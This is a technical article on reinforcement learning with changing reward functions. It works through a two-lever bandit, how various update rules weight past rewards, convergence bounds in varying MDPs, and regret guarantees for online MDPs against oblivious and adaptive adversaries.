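# What Policies Learn Under Drifting Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

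## Rewards, policies and the ways a reward can drift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and it receives a numerical reward for the result. Training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots tuned to their users' preferences are all trained with some version of this process. The rule that assigns the reward can change during training, although textbook theory usually treats it as fixed. Engineers may correct a grader that was marking right answers wrong, a company may retrain the model that scores its chatbot's replies, or the customers of a recommendation system may change their tastes. Any such change, gradual or sudden, counts as reward drift, and it is not obvious what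 the agent has learned by the end of training.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state is whatever matters about the present situation, such as a warehouse robot's position and the contents of its tray. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

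A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the simplest case, the situation is just the current state. When the agent observes only part of the state, a policy based only on the current observation is suboptimal, and the agent needs one that also uses its history (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step before it arrives. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Quicker routes therefore have slightly higher returns. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. There can be several optimal policies, but a finite MDP has at least one that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the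 same state.

An MDP with a single state is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent only chooses among levers, or arms, with unknown rewards.

### Learners and frozen policies

A policy needs an update rule to learn. Murphy writes this rule as an algorithm that takes the policy's current parameters (the weights, in a neural network) and the latest state, action and reward, and returns new parameters. The learner is the policy plus this rule, and when the rule is switched off, the policy is frozen.

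A frozen policy can still change its behaviour, so a change in behaviour does not show that the weights changed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys systems that adapt with fixed weights. The model receives a record of recent actions and rewards as part of its input, and acts differently when the record differs. The survey's check is to pair one observation with two different histories and see whether the policy's choices move in the direction that the better evidence supports. If an agent changes its habits soon after its reward changes while updates are running, the weights may have moved, or the policy may have inferred the change from its recent rewards. To tell which happened, one can freeze the weights and change the reward again, since the total reward the agent earned does not distinguish the two.

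A learner also goes through a long series of policies before its final one. The question of what it learned can be about the whole series or about the final frozen policy that somebody deploys. Most regret theory, which studies how much reward a learner forgoes against some benchmark, is about the whole series.

### Three kinds of drift

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the joint distribution of next state and reward stays the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise. This definition covers changes in both transitions and rewards. Reward drift is a change in the rewards, and it can happen while the transitions stay the same. Some changes, such as doubling every reward, leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by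 an angle that is zero exactly when both rank all policies alike.

How an agent can respond to a drift that matters depends on how much of the drift it can observe and whether its own behaviour causes it. The easiest case to handle is a known function that changes. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses a piecewise version, in which the reward function stays fixed between change times. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets reward and transitions depend on time throughout, and notes that the result can be viewed as a stationary MDP whose state includes the time. For example, if a warehouse robot's bonus for express parcels doubles on a set date, its reward function is unchanging once its state includes the date. But each date comes only once, so experience from last week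 helps this week only if the reward changes in an orderly way. For that reason, the 2019 paper also assumes that changes happen slowly.

A second possibility is that the environment switches between regimes that the agent cannot observe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes the hidden-mode MDP, in which all modes share the same states and actions but each has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and nothing tells the learner which mode applies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a Markov chain governs the switching, so the chance of moving to each mode depends only on the current one. The agent's only evidence about the mode comes from its own interactions, which it can in principle use to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden modes. Whether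 a change is hidden or known depends on the agent's information. For example, a correction to a grader is a hidden switch unless the agent's input announces it.

The remaining kind of drift arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the version in which developers periodically retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. The policy's behaviour in one round therefore helps determine its reward function in the next.

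*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the terms passive and active non-stationarity for this difference. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines passive non-stationarity as change that happens whatever the agent does, and active non-stationarity as change the agent can influence. A date-dependent bonus and a mode that switches by its own Markov chain are passive, while retraining on the policy's outputs is active. The 2020 review also allows for hybrids. A long training run for a language model could easily be one, if the reward model changes in response to the policy and somebody revises a grading guideline for unrelated reasons.

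### Value is linear in the reward

One piece of mathematics underlies much of what follows. It concerns the occupancy measure of a policy, written η(s, a): how often the policy takes action a in state s, with visits at later steps discounted by γ. Karwowski and colleagues define it as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability that the policy finds itself in state s and takes action a at step t. Now take the value of the policy under a reward function R and write out the expectation:

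V(R) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a).

The reward R(s, a) does not depend on t, so one can do the sum over time first. (With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the order of summation makes no difference.) The inner sum is then exactly η(s, a), which leaves

V(R) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a).

The dynamics and the policy determine η, and the reward only sets the weights on it. The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the value, and the value under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of the values under each. The same holds for the undiscounted long-run average reward if η stands for plain visit frequencies, as in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021).

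Suppose the reward function changes from episode to episode, R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₖ, while the transitions stay the same. A policy that stays fixed throughout has the same η in every episode, and its total value is

V(R₁) + … + V(Rₖ) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) [R₁(s, a) + … + Rₖ(s, a)],

which is k times its value under the average reward function. Whichever fixed policy does best over the whole run is therefore the one that is optimal for the average of the rewards. The order in which the rewards came makes no difference to it. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019), this is the working definition of the benchmark: the best occupancy measure in hindsight is the one that minimises the summed losses, a loss being a negative reward. The value formula of Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Adversarial MDPs via Linear Optimization*,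 has the same shape, with one factor for what the policy visits and another, different in each episode, for what those visits cost.

Averaging rewards differs from averaging behaviour. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. As the average reward gradually changes, the best policy can stay the same for a long time and then jump to another corner. The best policy for the average reward can also be one that was never the best at any single moment, as the example below shows.

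Drift can break each of the argument's conditions. If the transitions change too, the same policy has a different η in different episodes, so no single average reward sums up the run. If the reward changes in the middle of an episode, the states that the policy tends to visit early and late are scored by different rewards, and the plain average over time can mislead. The result also doesn't cover a policy that reads its past rewards and responds to them, since its η then depends on R. Under reward-model retraining, the sequence R₁, R₂, … depends partly on the policy that was running. One can still ask which fixed policy would have scored best on that sequence, but if developers had run that policy instead, the sequence would have been different.

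### The two-lever task

A simple example is a bandit with two levers and 1,000 rounds. In each round the agent pulls one lever, and each lever's payoff is 0 or 1, drawn independently. In regime A (rounds 1 to 600), the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. In regime B (rounds 601 to 1,000), the probabilities swap. Unless a variant specifies otherwise, the agent sees both levers' payoffs after every pull, which is called full-information feedback.

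*Regime Switching Bandits* (2020) studies a closely related problem, in which the payoffs of all arms depend on a shared unobserved regime that changes as a Markov chain. The two-lever task has a single swap at a set round, which simplifies the arithmetic.

| Policy | Regime A (600 rounds) | Regime B (400 rounds) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Always right | 120 | 320 | 440 |
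| Perfect tracking | 480 | 320 | 800 |

Perfect tracking means pulling the lever with the higher payoff rate in every round. A policy that could also foresee individual payoffs would earn more.

With only one state, the occupancy measure reduces to how often the policy pulls each lever. A policy that pulls left with a fixed probability p earns 0.2 + 0.6p a round in regime A and 0.8 − 0.6p in regime B, for a total of 440 + 120p. The best p is therefore 1, which agrees with the average rewards of 0.56 for left and 0.44 for right. Splitting pulls in proportion to those averages earns less. If regime A had lasted 499 of the 1,000 rounds instead of 600, the best fixed policy would have switched from always left to always right.

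If we add a third lever that pays 1 with probability 0.6 in both regimes, the best fixed policy is to always pull it. This earns 600 on average, more than always pulling the left lever, even though one of the other levers has a higher rate in each of the 1,000 rounds.

The linearity breaks when a policy reads past rewards. In the two-lever task, one such policy pulls whichever lever paid last round and tosses a coin if both paid or neither did. Except in the first round and the one just after the swap, it pulls the better lever 80 per cent of the time in either regime, and so earns 0.68 a round. If both levers instead paid at their average rate across the two regimes, 0.5, the policy would earn 0.5 a round. Over the whole of the original task, it collects about 679 without any parameter updates, compared with 560 for the best fixed lever.

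### Four candidate answers

By the end of round 1,000, a policy may have learned the latest reward, in which case it pulls right and would keep pulling right if its weights were frozen. It may have learned the average of the rewards it met, in which case it pulls left. Or it may infer the current reward from evidence, in which case it pulls right because right has been rewarded recently, and it would return to left if the rates swapped back, even with frozen weights.

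The fourth candidate is a stable proxy, a feature or goal that earned reward under every version of the reward, so training never removed it. The bare task offers little that could serve as one. But if a lamp above the levers lit up over the better lever in both regimes, a policy that went to the lamp would earn 0.8 a round before and after the swap, and no change in the reward function would ever have lowered its reward.

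In round 1,000, the policy that learned the latest reward, the one that infers the reward and the one that follows the lamp all pull right, at least on most runs. Only the averager can be identified by its choice. To tell the others apart, we have to test the frozen policies under changed conditions. We can swap the rates back, with no lamp in sight, and see which policies return to left, or move the lamp to the worse lever and see which policies follow it.

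## What simple learning rules remember of past rewards

In the two-lever task, the lever a learner prefers after the swap depends on how much weight its update rule still gives to the 600 rounds before the swap. For the simplest rules, we can calculate this weight exactly.

### Averages with and without fading

The simplest learner keeps an estimate Q of each lever's payoff and pulls the lever with the higher estimate. After the nth payoff Rₙ, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that payoff:

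Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + α(Rₙ − Qₙ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the step size. If α = 1/n, the rule becomes nQₙ₊₁ = (n − 1)Qₙ + Rₙ, so the estimate is the plain average of all n payoffs. The first payoff counts as much as the latest. If α is constant, repeated substitution gives

Qₙ₊₁ = (1 − α)ⁿQ₁ + Σᵢ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱRᵢ.

The weights add up to 1, and each new payoff multiplies all the earlier weights by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the latest 22 payoffs account for about 90 per cent of the weight.

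In the two-lever task the learner sees both payoffs, so it updates both estimates in every round. At the end of regime A, the expected estimates under either rule are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. After k rounds of regime B, the constant-step estimates are, in expectation,

left: 0.2 + 0.6(1 − α)ᵏ
right: 0.8 − 0.6(1 − α)ᵏ.

The estimates cross once (1 − α)ᵏ falls below one half. For α = 0.1, 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, so they cross after 7 rounds. The length of regime A does not affect this number.

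Under sample averaging, left's total payoff leads right's by 360 at the swap, and the lead shrinks by 0.6 a round after that. It would take 600 rounds to disappear, but regime B lasts only 400, so the learner is still pulling left at round 1,000. Its estimates are then 0.56 for left and 0.44 for right, the average rewards over the whole run. It earns the 560 that the best fixed lever would earn, minus a fraction of a reward lost to mistakes in the opening rounds.

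| Step size | Rounds of regime B before the expected estimates cross | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 600 | just under 560 |
| 0.01 | 69 | about 758 |
| 0.1 | 7 | about 795 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 764 |
| 1 | 1 | about 679 |

The totals fall again at large step sizes because they account for the randomness of the payoffs. At a step size of 0.5, the learner in effect follows the most recent round in which the two levers paid differently, so in a settled regime it chooses the wrong lever about 6 per cent of the time. At 1, it pulls whichever lever paid last round, like the earlier policy with a one-round memory. Once somebody switches off its updates, it keeps pulling one lever.

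Tracking is harder if the learner sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls. If it always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, then after the swap its estimate for left falls from 0.8 towards 0.2, while its estimate for right stays at 0.2 because it isn't pulling that lever. The expected estimates never cross, so the learner switches only after a run of bad luck on the left lever. If it instead picks a lever at random in one round out of ten, the expected estimates cross after about 23 rounds with α = 0.1, compared with 7 under full information. A learner that explores only at the start of training doesn't get this benefit, because it has stopped exploring by the time of the swap.

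Giving older rewards less weight can be useful even if the reward never changes. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver give a small example of a stationary problem where a learner that keeps tracking does better than any algorithm that converges. They report the same result in an application to computer Go. So a developer may have good reasons to use a constant step size that are unrelated to reward drift, and the learner will still give less weight to old rewards.

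### Policy gradient and the running sum

Many reinforcement learning systems, including most that fine-tune language models, adjust the policy directly instead of estimating payoffs. With two levers, the policy needs one parameter, a logit t, and pulls left with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). At t = 0 both levers are equally likely. If d is left's payoff rate minus right's, the expected reward is right's rate plus p·d, and its derivative with respect to t is p(1 − p)d.

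Policy gradient moves t in the direction of this derivative. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, then with s for time in rounds and η for the learning rate,

dt/ds = η p(1 − p) d(s).

Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = eᵗ + 2 + e⁻ᵗ = 2 + 2 cosh(t), dividing both sides by p(1 − p) gives

(2 + 2 cosh t) dt = η d(s) ds,

and integrating from t = 0 gives

2t + 2 sinh(t) = η × (the running sum of d).

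Differentiating the last line gives the one before it, which confirms the integration. The left-hand side is zero at t = 0 and increases with t, so t has the same sign as the running sum. The policy therefore prefers left whenever left has the higher cumulative payoff, regardless of the order of the rewards.

The sum is 360 at the swap and still 120 at round 1,000. With η = 0.1, the policy pulls left with probability 0.97 at the swap and 0.89 at round 1,000. Its preference would reverse only after 600 rounds of regime B, the same as for the sample-average learner. The policy collects a total reward of about 530, less than the best fixed lever, because it starts with no preference and builds a strong one slowly.

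The reversal is slow because the sum is large. Saturation does slow the logit near p = 1, where the factor p(1 − p) is tiny, but it slowed the logit just as much on the way up, so the two effects cancel.

The result depends on several assumptions. The policy starts at t = 0, and a different start adds a constant to the right-hand side. With η = 0.1, an initial 90 per cent preference for left has the same effect as about 221 extra rounds of regime A. The update is the plain gradient, without momentum or rescaling. Time is continuous, though with η = 0.1 taking one discrete step per round changes the left-hand side by less than 0.2 over the whole run, against a peak of 36. The gradients are exact, whereas real systems estimate them from sampled actions. Even if those estimates are right on average at every step, individual runs can still scatter around the calculated path.

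The most important assumption is that there are only two actions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies with any finite number of actions, also with exact gradients and a single input. When each action has its own independent logit, that logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. With two actions, this reduces to the equation above, except that the gap between the logits changes twice as fast. With three or more, the final policy can depend on the order of the rewards as well as their totals.

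The third lever always gives a reward of 0.6. During regime A, the right lever gives 0.2 and loses probability faster than the steady one. If all the levers start equally likely, then by the swap the steady lever is more than one and a half times as likely as the right one. Just after the swap, the policy's average reward is close to 0.2, so the advantages are about 0.4 for the steady lever and 0.6 for the right. Each logit's expected update is proportional to the lever's probability times its advantage, so the steady lever's logit rises faster and the policy first drifts towards the second-best option. Shang and colleagues prove that, even with a fixed reward, a mediocre output that starts more likely than the best one can delay policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time.

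### Entropy bonuses and weight decay

Practical systems rarely run plain policy gradient, and two common additions make it forget. One is an entropy bonus, extra reward for keeping the policy random, which developers add to encourage exploration. The entropy of the two-lever policy has derivative −t p(1 − p), so a bonus with coefficient β changes the equation to

dt/ds = η p(1 − p)(d − βt).

The bonus pulls the logit t back harder the further it is from zero, so t can never pass d/β. This limits the lead built up during regime A, so the preference reverses within a fixed number of rounds after the swap, however long regime A lasts.

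The other addition is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction λ at each step:

dt/ds = η p(1 − p)d − λt.

The solution is a sum of all past updates, each multiplied by e^(−λ × age). The constant-step learner's fading average weights past payoffs in the same way. The decay doesn't weaken when the policy puts most of its probability on one action, unlike the pull of the entropy bonus.

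| Policy gradient with η = 0.1 | Probability of left at the swap | Rounds of regime B before the preference reverses | Probability of right at round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.97 | 600 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.2 | 0.91 | about 180 | 0.84 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | about 60 | 0.75 |

These figures come from solving the equations above numerically. A policy that forgets faster also has a weaker preference for the better lever when rewards are stable. With this much weight decay, the learner pulls the worse lever a quarter of the time in a settled regime. Sliding windows and restarts, which discard old rewards outright, have a similar drawback because they leave less data to average.

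The regularizer also determines which preferences a policy returns to as it forgets. The entropy bonus pulls it towards an even choice between the levers. Fine-tuning of language models often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy. This penalty pulls the policy back to the reference's preferences as the old reward fades. In the two-lever case, its derivative is (t − t₀)p(1 − p), where t₀ is the reference policy's logit. In a neural network, a single logit depends on many shared weights, so shrinking the weights does not simply shrink one preference.

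### From convergence to a point to convergence to a neighbourhood

Unlike in the single-state problems so far, actions in a full MDP also affect later states. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this setting, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. In a fixed MDP, the estimates converge to the optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the learner can overcome bad initial estimates, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. The step size 1/n meets both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second, so its estimates keep fluctuating.

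If the MDP keeps changing, the estimates may have nothing to converge to. Each update pulls them towards the optimal values of the current MDP, which may be different at the next step. In *ε-MDPs*, Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002) keep the reward function fixed and let the transition probabilities vary from step to step, but only within a distance ε of those of a fixed "base" MDP. According to their section *MDPs in Varying Environments*, the most one can then expect is a close approximation to the base MDP's optimal values.

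In *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, another section of the paper, they prove that the largest error in the estimates is eventually no more than

2γMε/(1 − γ),

where M is the gap between the largest and smallest optimal value in the base MDP. The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that samples next states from the base MDP. The two can share the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. When they differ, the target is off by at most γM, so on average it is off by at most γMε. The factor 2/(1 − γ) allows for the error's effect on later targets, since Q-learning uses its own estimates to build them.

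*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) also lets the rewards vary, writing them as costs. Suppose that in the long run every reward stays within δ of its value in the base MDP. If two reward functions differ by at most δ everywhere, the value of any policy differs between them by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and the same bound holds for the optimal values. When only the rewards change, the paper's general theorem implies that Q-learning's estimates are, in the limit, within 4δ/(1 − γ)² of the base MDP's optimal values. This bound goes to zero with δ, which recovers ordinary convergence.

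The bound is a loose guide to how far off a learner will be. If the two levers swapped rates forever, the natural base would pay 0.5 on each lever, with δ = 0.3 and γ = 0. The radius would then be 1.2, although payoffs only range from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the radius is 400, although no value can exceed 100.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the learner follows the current reward. It requires the step sizes to shrink, and the learner's values approach those of the base MDP. It concerns only long-run behavior, so it allows any finite number of large deviations. If regime B continued forever, regime A would count as such a deviation, and the theorem would correctly predict that the sample-average learner ends up with regime B's values. But the learner would still pull left until round 1,200. Csáji and Monostori list finite-time bounds among the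 open problems.

A value that stays near several moving targets isn't always between them. In one example, two update rules act in turn on a single number. One has its fixed point at 1 and the other at −1. Each rule moves the number to the far side of its fixed point, 10 per cent closer to it than before. From 0, the number goes to 1.9, then −3.61, then 5.15, and eventually swings between values close to 19 and −19, far outside the interval between the two fixed points. Q-learning avoids this particular failure because raising its estimates can never lower its targets.

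Old estimates were more useful in their experiments. In one, a Q-learning system was scheduling jobs on 20 machines when a machine broke down, a new one became available, or jobs arrived or were cancelled. Continuing from the outdated estimates was much more efficient than starting from scratch. After a small change, most of what the learner knew was still true, which is a reason not to forget too quickly.

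In the other experiment, agents learned to cross 1,000 random grids with hidden mines. Reaching the goal was worth 100 and each step cost 5. The researchers added random noise to the costs at every step. Noise of up to 50 in either direction raised the average cost per episode only from −55.5 to −42.7 (lower is better), and noise of up to 100 raised it to −6.8. But the noise was redrawn each time around the same base cost, so averaging over a long history was the right response. A lasting change in reward, as in the two-lever task, is a harder test. Csáji and Monostori leave unbounded drift to future work, and note that the drift would have to be slow enough for the learner to keep up.

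## Competing with the best fixed policy when rewards change arbitrarily

Csáji and Monostori's bound is informative only if the rewards stay close to a fixed base. Regret theory can drop that requirement and let the rewards change arbitrarily. The learner then aims to earn nearly as much as the best fixed policy would have earned on the same sequence of rewards.

### Online MDPs and static regret

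*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) sets out the basic model. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay fixed, and the learner knows the transition probabilities from the start. The reward function rₜ, with values between 0 and 1, can change at every step. After each action, the learner sees all of rₜ, including the rewards for states it was not in. One example is a shop manager who knows the distribution of demand, while prices and storage costs change for outside reasons.

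The theory models the worst case as an adversary who chooses the reward functions. A guarantee against this adversary holds for every sequence of rewards, whatever produced it.

No learner can match perfect tracking against every sequence. Suppose that in each of the 1,000 rounds of a two-lever problem a fair coin decides which lever pays 1, and the other pays 0. Every learner then earns 500 on average, while somebody who foresaw the coin would earn 1,000. Theorists therefore use a weaker benchmark, the best single policy in hindsight. Static regret over T steps is

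Regret(T) = max over π of E[Σₜ rₜ(s′ₜ, a′ₜ)] − E[Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where (s′ₜ, a′ₜ) are the states and actions that the fixed policy π would have gone through, and (sₜ, aₜ) are the learner's own. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per step against the benchmark shrinks to zero or below.

Some regret is unavoidable even against this benchmark. After the 1,000 coin flips, the luckier lever will have paid about 512.6 on average, so every learner's expected regret is about 12.6. Over T flips it is about 0.4√T, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

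Because value is linear in the reward, the benchmark policy is the optimal policy for the average of the reward functions. Like the steady third lever added to the two-lever task, it may not be the best choice at any single moment.

When rewards change at every step, this equivalence also requires the influence of the starting state to fade. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, give an example of a process that alternates between two states. The reward is 1 in state 1 at even steps and in state 2 at odd steps, and 0 otherwise. Both states have an average reward of one half, but an agent that starts in state 1 at step 0 earns 1 at every step, while one that starts in state 2 earns nothing. The mixing time measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. If it does fade and the adversary fixes the rewards in advance, the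 best policy's totals under the actual rewards and under the averaged reward differ by at most a fixed multiple of the mixing time, however long the run.

### An experts algorithm in every state

With only one state, the problem is called prediction with expert advice, and the standard solution is an experts algorithm such as weighted majority. The algorithm chooses actions at random. After each round, it multiplies each action's probability by c raised to the power of that action's reward, where c is slightly more than 1, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds between two actions therefore depend only on the difference between their total rewards so far. The choice must be random because, if a learner always pulled whichever of two levers had the higher total, an adversary could put every payoff on the other lever. The learner would then earn nothing over T rounds, while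 one of the levers would pay at least T/2.

One could treat every deterministic policy of an MDP as an expert, but with 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion of them. Even-Dar and colleagues use the structure of the MDP instead. Their algorithm, MDP-E, puts a separate experts algorithm in each state, with the actions available there as its experts. At each step:

1. The probabilities held in all the states together make up the current policy πₜ, and the learner acts on it.
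2. The learner sees the reward function rₜ.
3. It computes the action values Qₜ(s, a) of πₜ as though rₜ were going to last forever. Each is the total reward, measured relative to the long-run average of πₜ, from taking action a in state s and following πₜ afterwards.
4. It gives the experts algorithm in each state s the numbers Qₜ(s, a) as the rewards of the actions.

Ordering stock costs the shop manager money today, but the action value of ordering also includes the sales that the stock makes possible, calculated at today's prices. The experts algorithm in each state can therefore use only that state's action values and still account for later consequences.

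The proof rests on an identity. Let ρₜ(π) be the long-run average reward of π under rₜ, and let d*(s) be how often the benchmark policy π* is in state s in the long run. Then

ρₜ(π*) − ρₜ(πₜ) = Σₛ d*(s) [Qₜ(s, π*) − Qₜ(s, πₜ)].

The overall gap is the sum of this over all the steps. The weights d*(s) don't change with t, so we can sum over time separately in each state. Each state's sum is the regret of its local experts algorithm against the actions of π*, and experts algorithms keep this regret small. The overall gap is the average of these regrets, weighted by d*(s). The weights add up to 1, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of states, and the learner never needs to know d*.

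### The cost of being in the wrong state

The identity compares long-run averages, as if the states immediately followed each new policy's long-run distribution. But the learner's current state also depends on its earlier policies. The bound on this mismatch uses the mixing time τ, where one step under any policy multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most e^(−1/τ). With τ = 10, at most about a tenth of the original distance remains after 23 steps.

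Changing the policy slowly limits the mismatch. A learner that switched policies abruptly every few steps could spend most of its time in states that suit none of them. At step t, the experts algorithms change the action probabilities in any state by at most √(ln A / t), summed over the A actions. A policy from k steps ago therefore differs from the current one by at most about 2k√(ln A / t), and its effect on the current state has shrunk to a fraction e^(−k/τ). The sum of k·e^(−k/τ) over all k is about τ², so the mismatch at step t is at most about 2τ²√(ln A / t). Over T steps this adds up to at most about 4τ²√(T ln A), the largest term in the regret bound.

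The bound is weak for short runs. With two actions and τ = 10, it allows a regret of about 333,000 over a million steps, which is a third of the largest possible reward. Over a hundred million steps, that share falls to about 3 per cent.

### Choosing occupancy measures directly

In 2013, Zimin and Neu proposed a different method for MDPs that run in episodes. The learner chooses an occupancy measure directly instead of adjusting action probabilities state by state. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) uses the same idea for a process that never restarts.

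Frequencies η(s, a) are a possible occupancy measure if they are non-negative, add up to 1, and imply that the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. These constraints are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. The learner has to choose a point in this polytope to maximise a linear function that changes at every step.

The point with the highest total reward so far can jump from one corner to another after a small change in the totals. The method therefore picks the point that maximizes total reward so far plus an entropy bonus, which keeps the choice away from the corners and makes it move smoothly. The learner then turns the chosen point η back into a policy by taking action a in state s with probability η(s, a) divided by the sum of η(s, ·) over all actions. With a single state and a fixed weight on the entropy, this rule is weighted majority again.

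Rivera Cardoso and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(τT(ln S + ln A)) · ln T, where S is the number of states. This bound depends much less on the mixing time than the MDP-E bound does, but it grows slightly with the number of states.

The learner does not need to know the transitions in advance. *Online Convex Optimization In Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) combines entropy regularization with learning the transitions, for episodes of L steps. Not knowing the transitions makes the regret proportional to the number of states rather than to its logarithm.

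### When the learner sees only its own reward

A learner usually sees only the reward it receives, which is called bandit feedback. The standard remedy is to estimate the rest of the reward function. If the learner pulls left with probability 0.25 and receives 1, it estimates the reward as 4 for left and 0 for right. When it pulls right, it estimates 0 for left. The estimate for left therefore averages 0.25 × 4 = 1, the correct value. But the estimates are noisy, especially for actions the learner rarely takes, so it has to keep trying every action.

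In *Online Markov decision processes under bandit feedback*, Neu, György and colleagues gave the first rigorous bound for this case, of order T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), when the learner knows the transitions. Later work reduced this to √T under the extra condition that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

The mixing assumption is strong because it requires the effect of the starting state to fade under every policy. A robot that can stay in either of two rooms violates it, since under the policy "stay where you are" the robot never leaves the room it started in. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption for MDPs with deterministic transitions. They assume little more than that every state can be reached from every other, and their regret grows as T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor.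 Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2022), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, report that the best possible rate without mixing is T^(2/3) under bandit feedback, and they prove a rate of √T under full information. Regret is worse under bandit feedback because the learner has to move between states to learn their rewards, and it loses reward on each trip.

| Rewards seen | Transitions | Order of the regret bound | Source |
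|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known, mixing | τ²√(T ln A) | Even-Dar and colleagues |
| All | Known, mixing | √(τT(ln S + ln A)) · ln T | Rivera Cardoso and colleagues |
| All | Unknown, T episodes of L steps | L·S·√(A·T), up to logarithms | Rosenberg and Mansour |
| Only those received | Known, mixing | T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3) | *Online Markov decision processes under bandit feedback* |
| Only those received | Known, deterministic, no mixing | T^(3/4)√(ln T) | Arora and colleagues |

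Similar bounds are possible even if the adversary also changes the transitions. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) proves a bound of order τ²√(T ln N) against the best of N policies, provided that every policy mixes under every transition model. When the transitions change, the benchmark is no longer the optimal policy for an average reward, and the paper's algorithm is practical only when N is fairly small.

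### Rewards that react to the learner

The guarantees so far assume an oblivious adversary, one that fixes the whole sequence of rewards in advance. An adaptive adversary can choose each reward after seeing what the learner has done. Experts algorithms keep their regret bounds against an adaptive adversary when there is only one state, but they can lose those bounds when there are several, as Yu and colleagues show with a three-state example.

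From state 1, the agent goes left to state 2 or right to state 3, then returns to state 1. (There is a small chance that it stays in state 1, so the process mixes.) State 1 gives no reward. When the agent goes left, the adversary puts a reward of 1 on state 3, and when the agent goes right, the adversary puts it on state 2, so the agent never receives a reward. But with the recorded rewards, at least one of "always left" and "always right" would have collected a constant share of the rewards the agent missed, so regret grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues claim that their bound allows an adaptive adversary, but this example meets their mixing condition, so the claim looks too strong.

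The result is odd, because no policy could have done better. If the agent had always gone left, the reward would always have been on the right. Static regret evaluates the fixed policy on rewards that were set in response to the learning agent's behaviour, not the fixed policy's.

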